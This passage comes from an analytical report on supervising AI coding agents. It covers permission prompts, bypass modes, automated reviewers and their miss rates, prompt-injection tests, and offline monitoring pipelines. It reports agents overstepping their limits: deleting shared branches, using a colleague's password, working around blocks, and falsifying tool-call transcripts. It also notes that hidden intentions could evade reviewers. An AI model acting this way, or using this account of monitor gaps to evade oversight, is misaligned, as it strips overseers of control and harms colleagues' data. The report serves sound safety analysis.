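It is also unclear how much of the change comes from experience. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been different from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time steered newcomers towards approving each action.

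In the API data, supervision also declined as tasks got harder. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Most of the actions carried little risk. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, though in a sample of this size that is still about 8,000 actions.

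By May, Anthropic's engineers were more cautious about this style of supervision. They wrote that it "too is fallible", because it needs a user technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off course. They expected it to work less well as agents write more complicated commands and users run several agents at once.

### Prompts, plans and bypassed checks

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer figures. The company published the post in August to justify changing the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

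Users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Many people had also weakened the prompts without turning them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with allow-rules. Allowing Python permits nearly everything, because Claude can write a Python program to do what would otherwise require approval. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

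Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. This figure is less informative because it combines people who removed every check with people who were tired of approving the same harmless test.

Some of the 25% of sessions that bypassed the checks were proper use, since Anthropic recommends bypass mode for isolated containers, but the post does not report how many sessions ran in one. At least some people choose the mode to avoid the prompts. The post reports that Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks.

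### Careless users, bad prompts or better supervision

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a perfectly attentive person would still approve 99%. To measure attention, researchers have to plant dangerous commands and count how many of them people catch. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people caught only 13.6%. Many users evidently approve commands without reading them closely.

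The design of the prompts explains much of this. A plan appears once, in ordinary language, and concerns something the user has an opinion about. A permission prompt shows a single command, and a developer may see dozens or hundreds a day. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans, but not that they catch dangers. The button for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning", and many who click it may only want a different approach.

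The strongest evidence against permission prompts comes from sandboxing. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84% in internal use. A fixed boundary could therefore have replaced most of the approval decisions, and asking users to make them anyway used up attention they needed for the rest.

Evidence also suggests that people are sensibly moving to supervising whole tasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. Instructions from users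 the model rated as experts led to about 12, compared with five for novices, so the people who delegated most were often those who understood the task best.

Having people approve plans while the agent decides how to carry them out is a practical way to get work done, but it leaves a safety gap because overeager actions usually come from decisions made during execution. Someone who approves a plan to publish the new README has not approved using a colleague's password to do it, and the plan may not mention the password. Reviewing plans therefore cannot replace limits on what the agent can access.

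In the best-supported arrangement, people review the plan, the agent does routine work in a sandbox, and it asks for approval only before the few actions that are irreversible or affect others. This is close to what Casper and Mindermann recommend. In February, Anthropic also argued against rules requiring a person to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that position, but its data on approval fatigue support it.

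In February, Anthropic described Claude's pauses to ask questions as an important form of oversight and encouraged other developers to train their models to do the same. But according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode, the new default, nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them. The loss for safety may be modest, since only 11% of Claude's pauses in the February study were to get approval before acting, but a question about a vague request can also prevent an overeager action.

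The right balance also depends on the user. Outside software, use of Claude Code is growing fastest among managers, salespeople and lawyers. Many of them cannot judge a shell command, even if they read it carefully. Anthropic's engineers conclude that isolation should be strongest where users are least able to evaluate what the agent is about to do.

### Who answers for an unsafe setting

The first time a user starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, Claude Code shows a warning and asks them to accept responsibility for what happens without permission checks. Once they accept, later sessions skip the warning. Anthropic also prevents a project's settings from switching the mode on, so that a stranger's code can't remove the checks. Administrators can disable the mode for a whole organisation.

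There are good reasons to offer a setting that turns off approval prompts. Inside a properly isolated container, prompts add little protection. OpenAI tells users to run Codex with full access in containers where Codex's own sandbox cannot work, provided the container supplies the isolation. Removing the setting might also achieve little, since people who want no prompts can write an allow-rule with almost the same effect.

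But warning users does not settle who is responsible. Users can accept a risk to their own files, but they cannot accept one for colleagues who share a database the agent can reach. A developer whose records show that a quarter of sessions start without checks can no longer treat the setting as one that only a few experts choose.

Casper and Mindermann hold whoever controls the product responsible for enforcing isolation. For Codex, Claude Code and Antigravity, that is the company that also trained the model. When another firm builds an agent on the same model, the responsibility falls to that firm or to the organisation and cloud platform that run the agent. This division is reasonable because the developer of a coding agent chooses the default, writes the warning and sees how people use both. The customer is still responsible for the passwords and systems it connects.

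Anthropic could go beyond warnings and require a sandbox for every bypass session. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code already will not start in bypass mode with full administrator rights unless it detects that it is in a sandbox. Extending that requirement would block some users whose isolation the software fails to detect.

OpenAI is stricter with its own staff, who cannot override its mandatory sandbox. Administrators at other companies can impose similar limits, but individual users have no administrator to do this for them.

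## Automated reviewers that replace human approval

An automated reviewer handles most approval prompts, so the user faces few interruptions but actions are still checked. Claude Code calls this auto mode, and Codex calls it Auto-review. Codex's reviewer handles requests to go beyond what the sandbox and settings allow, while Claude Code's handles most commands, with or without a sandbox.

### A branch deletion under auto mode

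In one case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches". Claude lists the branches on the shared server, picks those whose names match a pattern, and proposes a command to delete them.

Claude Code first compares the command with the user's own rules, which can block it, allow it or require the user's approval. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python command. Claude can also read files and edit most files in the working folder without review. The branch deletion is a shell command that no rule covers, so it goes to the reviewer.

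The reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier, receives the user's messages, Claude's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. It does not receive Claude's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or tool results, which can contain prompt injections. (A separate filter scans tool results and warns Claude about suspicious text.) Without this information, the reviewer often cannot tell where Claude got a target from. Here it can read the deletion command but not the list that shows who owns each branch.

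The reviewer first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the command, it reads the same material again and reasons before deciding.

The reviewer judges authorisation using four tiers of rules. It blocks some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, whatever the user has written. It blocks a longer list of destructive actions unless a listed exception applies or the user has explicitly asked for the action. A general request does not count as explicit. Nobody mentioned the shared server, so the reviewer should block the deletion.

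Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a page of the Claude Code manual, explains that a user who does want the branches deleted has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. That approval normally covers one action. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The reviewer looks for these limits in the conversation each time it checks an action, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long history. A written deny rule is not lost this way.

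After a block, Claude receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the refusal. It might delete only the local branches, or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Automated jobs have nobody to prompt, so Anthropic originally ended them at this point. In the current version, Claude keeps working, though the blocked action still does not run. This is more convenient, but it removes a limit on an agent that keeps trying.

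### An upload under Auto-review

Suppose Codex, working on the README job, tries to turn its diagram into an image by sending the project's private files to an online service. The sandbox has no network access, so Codex has to request permission. Auto-review sends the request to a second Codex agent instead of the user. OpenAI's manual page for the feature, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps the same limits.

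OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's. It reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request. It can also look things up, although it rarely does. It does not see the agent's hidden reasoning. The tool results help it work out what the files contain, but also expose it to any instructions planted there.

The reviewer weighs how clearly the user authorised the action against how much harm it could do. OpenAI's policy requires it to block transfers of private data to untrusted destinations, searches for passwords, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions that may be irreversible. The policy allows it to approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. This user only asked for a diagram, so the reviewer should refuse the upload.

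Codex then receives the reasons for the refusal and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by another route. It must find a materially safer alternative, perhaps a drawing program already on the computer, or stop and ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer examines and can refuse again.

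### What happens to 10,000 actions

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex at work inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

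Interruptions fell from 720 to 3, consistent with OpenAI's statement that Codex stops for a person roughly 200 times less often. Because of the sandbox, 93% of the actions needed no decision from a person or the reviewer. The reviewer approved 99% of the rest.

The snapshot is good evidence of convenience but not of safety, since a reviewer that approved everything would have interrupted nobody. Judging safety would require knowing how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous, which the snapshot does not include.

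### First measurements

Anthropic tested auto mode before launch on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and found a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. It then tested the reviewer on 52 real overeager actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The reviewer missed about 9 of them (17%).

That rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to recognise.

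Many of the misses come from the second look, which uses reasoning. The quick first look alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but raised false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary ones. Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user wrote "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history.

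OpenAI reported that Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions in synthetic cases covering unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Synthetic cases may be easier to catch than the mistakes agents actually make, so the figure does not show that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's.

Trębacz and colleagues report that people and models trying to defeat Auto-review misled it into approving some commands. They also warn that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

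### The experiment with 1,053 testers

A reviewer that misses one dangerous action in ten is an improvement only if people miss more than that. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Auto mode judged the same commands.

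| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 89% of the commands and the testers caught 13.6%. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone. If people review as these testers did, keeping the approval prompts as a second check would stop almost no additional commands.

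The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is some of the best evidence for approval fatigue, although the testers who saw the most prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways.

It is less clear how well the 13.6% figure applies to people at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm, but people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The more serious problem is that the testers did not know the project, and knowing it is the main advantage that real users have. A developer may recognise at once that a branch belongs to a colleague, which neither a paid tester nor an automated reviewer can tell from the command.

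The commands were also "clearly dangerous", whereas overeager actions tend to look like sensible steps towards the user's goal. The result is therefore strong evidence that people approve obviously dangerous commands, but weaker evidence about how they handle subtle dangers. Anthropic did not report how often either side blocked harmless commands in the study.

The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constantly asking people for confirmation does not make them behave safely, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

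### Sessions from ordinary use

Anthropic also compared the two forms of approval in real work from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

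Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects and real users. But the users chose their own modes, and those who chose auto mode may have worked on different tasks. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged a larger share of auto mode sessions, many for trivial reasons, the rate of serious harm among those flagged would look lower even if auto mode were no safer. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions or the share flagged in each mode, so outsiders cannot rule this out.

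Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked while its own staff were using Claude. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of containers and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The reviewer catches serious mistakes, but these cases don't show how many it misses.

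### Requests that leave the limits unstated

The most critical evidence comes from requests that don't specify exactly what the agent may change. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, which asked Claude to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" in a simulated system that also contained similar jobs the user had no right to cancel.

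Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected at least one forbidden target. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 (81%) through and blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions. Claude completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks, so the reviewer made little difference.

Part of the failure came from auto mode's design. Auto mode does not review edits in the working folder, because the user can normally inspect and undo them later. When Claude could not find the usual command for a job, it often edited the file that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect. As a result, 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the reviewer. The reviewer missed the other 64, which were 70% of the 91 forbidden actions that did reach it.

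Ji and colleagues' 81% is compatible with Anthropic's 17% because the two tests used different cases. Anthropic used mistakes from its employees' ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they warn against treating their rate as an estimate for everyday use. They also ran each request only once, with one model, and had another model label the actions, although a person agreed with 44 of 50 labels.

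In a later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for the high rate. They ran the same 128 requests in newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and in Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. The reviewers approved 54% of forbidden actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. Codex's reviewer blocked a slightly larger share of permitted actions than of forbidden ones.

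But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the tool results. A user might ask for the removal of old files without mentioning that only the user's own files were fair game. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence with the missing limits and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
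|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(Claude Code's starting figure differs from the 54% above because the reviewer did not always give the same answer about the same 24 actions.)

The original tests penalised reviewers for breaking rules that nobody had given them, which was arguably unfair to OpenAI's reviewer, whose policy lets it approve actions with limited impact. This objection is weaker for Anthropic's reviewer, because Anthropic wrote at launch that everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised "until the user says otherwise". Anthropic's own examples of what auto mode should block include an agent that, when a user asks it to "cancel my job", picks the job with the most similar name. By that standard, a reviewer that cannot tell whose job it is should block the action.

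Yang and colleagues found that the reviewers in Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more forbidden actions when they used a stronger model. Claude Code's reviewer missed fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever it had to reason about an action, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Its false alarms on permitted actions rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

More information did help once the limits were clear. In a common test procedure, reviewers that knew the limits but saw no tool results missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations, because a job number does not show who owns the job. With tool results, they missed 4%. In Anthropic's own early tests, however, adding Claude's messages and tool results together made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. The two findings are compatible if tool results help the reviewer and the agent's own account of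 its behaviour makes it worse, but neither test separates these effects for auto mode.

When the limits were stated, Codex's reviewer also often recognised that the user had not authorised an action but approved it anyway because the damage would be small. It did this for 16 of 30 such actions that it rated as medium risk. The user has still not given permission in these cases, even if the only damage is that a colleague loses a job.

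The simplest remedy may be to tell the agent its limits before it acts. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. But they took those limits from the benchmark's answer key, and few users will write such complete instructions. Without complete instructions, agents tend to guess. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a separate benchmark of vague instructions, reports that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. Asking the user would often make the limits clear, but auto mode discourages Claude from asking clarifying questions.

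### What Anthropic has changed

Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information and stricter rules. Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the reviewer. The reviewer also takes into account whether code is going to a public or private destination. The current list of blocked actions includes changes on a shared computing cluster that go beyond what the user named. It also includes deleting stored resources that Claude did not create, unless the user named them. These rules address the kind of mistake that Ji and colleagues studied.

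Claude Code still lets Claude edit files in the working folder without review, except for protected files such as Claude Code's own settings. This is sensible for ordinary code but risky when a file controls a live system.

It is hard to tell how much the reviewer has improved on vague requests. The 54% that Yang and colleagues measured in November should be compared with 70%, not 81%, because it covers only actions that reached the reviewer. They also used a newer agent, which proposed far fewer forbidden actions, and the 54% is based on only 24 of them.

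The evidence of improvement is clearer for deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic for two weeks and inserted synthetic harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against the examples Apollo shared, and Apollo then tested it again, including on examples Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was given. The 7% miss rate is for deliberate attacks and does not apply to everyday mistakes.

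### The prompt-injection test

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test how well agents resist prompt injections. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which a successful attack could have led to stolen data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

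Auto mode contributed little to this result, because even with all permission checks off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Auto-review made a larger difference, because 19.03% of the attacks on Sol succeeded with full access. Codex still did worse, mainly because its underlying model was easier to mislead.

The test has other limits. Its designers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, not the systems being tested, and a determined attacker would adapt. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which lacked the protections in either company's browser extension. In addition, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

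Willison wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved prompt injection. Later in August, he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that, by Rehberger's account, works 80% of the time.

### The new default and the average user

Auto mode began as an optional research preview for teams. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer alternative to skipping permissions. Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code in August 2026 and announced the same default in October for most Claude apps, which many non-programmers use.

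Making an automated reviewer the default requires stronger evidence than offering it as an option, because a default also applies to people who would have read their approval prompts carefully. Anthropic justified making auto mode the default by testing whether it was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts".

This is a fair test for choosing between auto mode and manual prompts. Most users never change a default, and Anthropic has good evidence that many users approve commands without reading them. Keeping a check that people ignore would make users seem more in control than they are. Those who want the prompts can switch back.

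Auto mode also changes how much agents do. If people leave Claude running for longer, it will propose more dangerous actions, and could do more harm in total even though auto mode misses a smaller share of them. In the tester experiment, auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands and people missed 86%, so Claude would have to propose almost eight times as many for auto mode to let more through than people do. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which suggests that dangerous proposals increase by much less than that. For obvious dangers, auto mode very probably reduces the total harm.

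The case for automated reviewers is weaker when requests are ambiguous. Nobody has measured how well users would review the actions in the stress tests. Users might approve them too, but they know which jobs and files are theirs, and the automated reviewer often does not. An average also combines careless users working on private hobby projects with careful users who have access to a company's live systems. For the careful users, an automated reviewer may be a worse check than their own review.

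An automated reviewer can also make the same mistake for everyone who uses it, whereas people's mistakes vary. An attack that defeats auto mode may work against a large share of Claude Code's users until Anthropic fixes the flaw, and comparing the reviewer with one average user leaves out this risk.

The average user is therefore a reasonable standard for judging the default on ordinary coding work, but too low a standard for actions that could seriously or irreversibly harm other people. For those actions, the default is better compared with the safest practical arrangement, which combines a sandbox, an automated reviewer and a person's approval for a few named actions. Claude Code supports this arrangement, but users or their administrators have to set it up. For example, they can write a rule that requires a person's approval before Claude publishes code, although Anthropic warns that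 such a rule can miss the same command written in a different form.

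## Monitoring agents while they work and afterwards

Automated reviewers check one action at a time and miss some dangerous ones. Monitoring gives the developer more chances to catch those actions. A live monitor runs during the task and can stop it, while an offline monitor reviews the agent's logs after it has acted.

A live monitor can prevent harm, but it has to decide quickly, often before it is clear what the agent is going to do, and each false alarm interrupts someone's work. An offline monitor can review the whole task afterwards with a slower, more capable model, without making anyone wait. But if an agent sends private files to an outside address, an offline monitor can only reveal the leak once it has happened, perhaps in time to change the passwords in the files but not to get the files back. In March 2026, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two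 hours before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen.

Offline monitoring is better suited to harm that builds up slowly. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that companies worry that a misaligned model could use its access to sabotage their safety work. If a monitor detects a sabotaged experiment a day later, researchers can still discard the result before they rely on it.

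### Actions, reasoning and internal activity

A monitor can read an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before acting), or both. Suppose an agent updating a README opens a settings file containing a colleague's password. The action alone is ambiguous, because agents often have good reasons to open settings files. But if the agent has just written that it will use the password to publish its change, a monitor that reads the reasoning can raise an alarm before the agent does so.

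There is some evidence that this works. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, but the company later tried them on the records. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had used hindsight during the investigation to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the result probably overstates how well they would detect unfamiliar behaviour.

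Reasoning text helps only if it reflects what the model is doing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that research by Anthropic and others has found cases where it does not. The Decoder described tests in which models used words such as "illusions" with unclear meanings that kept changing. Some of the models worked out the right action and then chose a different one.

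Training can make this worse. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down but still have them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to minimise this risk. Anthropic also tries not to train on the chain of thought, but found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs. In April 2026 it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, partly to fix the problem.

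Monitors that check an agent's actions do not depend on the agent's reasoning being honest, but they need an accurate record of those actions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that agents in the July breach learned to falsify their tool calls, so the transcripts no longer matched what the agents had done.

OpenAI now also uses classifiers to inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word), according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach adds new safeguards* (2026). The classifiers pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the order of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.

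### From a log to a decision

Suppose the README agent works inside an AI company and uses the colleague's password, and no live check stops it. The company can still catch the action afterwards if the record of it survives several steps.

The company's software first has to record the session, including the request, the reasoning, the tool calls and their results, but some of this can go missing. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the July breach, they estimated that the transcripts lacked about 10% of the agents' activity, because environments had reset or runs had ended early.

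An AI monitor then reads the transcript and flags it if something looks suspicious. There are far more flags than people could read, so other models filter and summarise them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

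A person examines what remains and decides whether it is serious enough to escalate. For the stolen password, escalating could mean alerting the security team, cancelling the password and pausing the agent.

Any of these steps can miss the case. The monitor may classify the use of the password as permitted, or a summary may leave out whose password it was. The people who review flags at the end of the process also make mistakes. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flawed training environments, and in some cases its human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left the flawed environments in use for longer.

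A monitoring system can also get worse without anyone deciding to weaken it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* covers an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who applied methods from aviation and nuclear safety to a typical AI developer. They warn that when a company introduces a new model, its monitor keeps applying rules based on the previous model's behaviour until someone updates them. Staff may also remove rules that have never caught anything, although a rule against a rare disaster would also have caught nothing. The researchers worked from public descriptions, so they could identify ways such a system could fail but not measure how often it does.

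### How the losses multiply

A monitoring system can lose most dangerous actions even if every step works fairly well. The rates in this example are invented:

| Step | Invented rate | Dangerous actions left, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The company monitors the output | 90% | 900 |
| The automated monitor flags it | 80% | 720 |
| The flag passes the filters and reaches a person | 70% | 504 |
| The person escalates it | 90% | about 454 |

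The system catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 45%, of the dangerous actions and misses about 55%. If the company raised coverage from 90% to 99.9% and changed nothing else, the system would still catch only about 50%. If the company instead left coverage at 90% and improved the filters so that 95% of correct flags reached a person, the system would catch about 62%.

The multiplication is valid only if each rate describes the cases that reached that step, so a company cannot simply combine results from separate tests. Every step may succeed on an obvious attack while several fail on a subtle one, and multiplying the average rates would then understate how much the system catches.

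A company also has more than one chance to catch an agent that misbehaves repeatedly. If it has a 45% chance of catching each action, and those chances are independent, it will catch at least one of three about 83% of the time. The chances often won't be independent, because a monitor that misunderstands an action once will probably misunderstand it again. A model that knew the monitor's weaknesses could also choose actions the monitor was likely to miss.

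### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, according to Help Net Security. A frontier reasoning model reviews each session about 30 minutes after it ends.

That figure covers only coding agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks in July and August examining the system, with access to OpenAI's code and staff. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) gives the resulting estimates. About 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring, but only about 75% to 94% of the agent traffic that stronger models handled through OpenAI's API was. The API range is very uncertain. OpenAI's August account is vaguer than its March figure, referring only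 to "a significant majority" of internal coding agent use.

People review very little of this activity. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) calculates from OpenAI's figures that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 internal coding sessions went to human review. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. (Help Net Security gives an apparently older figure of about thirty summaries a week.) The paper estimates that Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read at most about one in a million.

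These tiny shares do not prove that the monitoring is bad, because most of what agents do is harmless and paying people to read more of it would achieve little. Neither company has published the more important figure, the share of dangerous activity that reaches human reviewers.

GovAI found published information about offline monitoring from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how many pass the later filters. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. In the invented example, Anthropic's result would correspond to the 80%, and outsiders would still not know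 the 70% or the second 90%.

GovAI wants companies to publish four figures:

- the share of model output they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to a person
- the share of those attacks that the person escalates
- the time between an attack and its detection

The synthetic attacks also have to resemble real ones, or the second and third figures will mean little.

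Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research propose testing the whole monitoring process at once. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in, across all its agents' activity and count how many got past both the monitors and the people. American airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds. The test would also reveal gaps in coverage, which a company would miss if it tested only the activity it already monitors. The results could still make the system look better than it is, since people who suspect a test tend to behave differently.

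Human review has the least evidence behind it of any part of the process. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who handle flags at Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated its summaries or its human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

Human review is also slow. Anthropic reports that people almost always review a flagged transcript within a week of the session, and within a few days when a model is new. That may be fast enough to find sabotaged research, but it is far too slow to stop an intrusion. A sudden rise in flags would lengthen the delay. Pistillo and colleagues point out that at 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags from one incident would take about two years to review. Staff would surely work faster in an emergency, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

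### The long-running internal model

OpenAI reports that checking single actions was not enough for a model it built for long tasks. The model could work on a problem for very long periods, and in May 2026 OpenAI announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. During a limited internal trial, staff found that when something blocked the model, it often kept looking for another route, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. It also sometimes did things that users had told it not to do.

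Each step could look acceptable by itself even if the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. A reviewer that checks each action separately can miss this, especially if the model learns from refusals what the reviewer looks for.

OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the agent's whole sequence of actions. If the agent seems to be bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI also made long sessions easier to inspect. It had found that its models failed to retain instructions during long tasks, so it trained this model to retain them.

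Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One miss was a failed attempt to access other employees' computing resources. In the first weeks after access resumed, OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

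The case is a good argument for monitoring whole sequences, but it is only modest evidence of how well this monitor works. OpenAI did not publish the number of replays or the miss rate, and it chose tasks whose failures it already knew about. The weeks without a serious incident are reassuring only if the monitor would have detected one. In at least one case before the pause, the model openly described how it was getting around a check, both to the user and in its reasoning, and a model that hid its intentions would be harder to catch.

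Mowshowitz accepted in thezvi that a trial like this can work if the failures OpenAI finds lead it to the underlying problem. But he wrote that the company is "sitting on a time bomb" if it only patches one failure after another.

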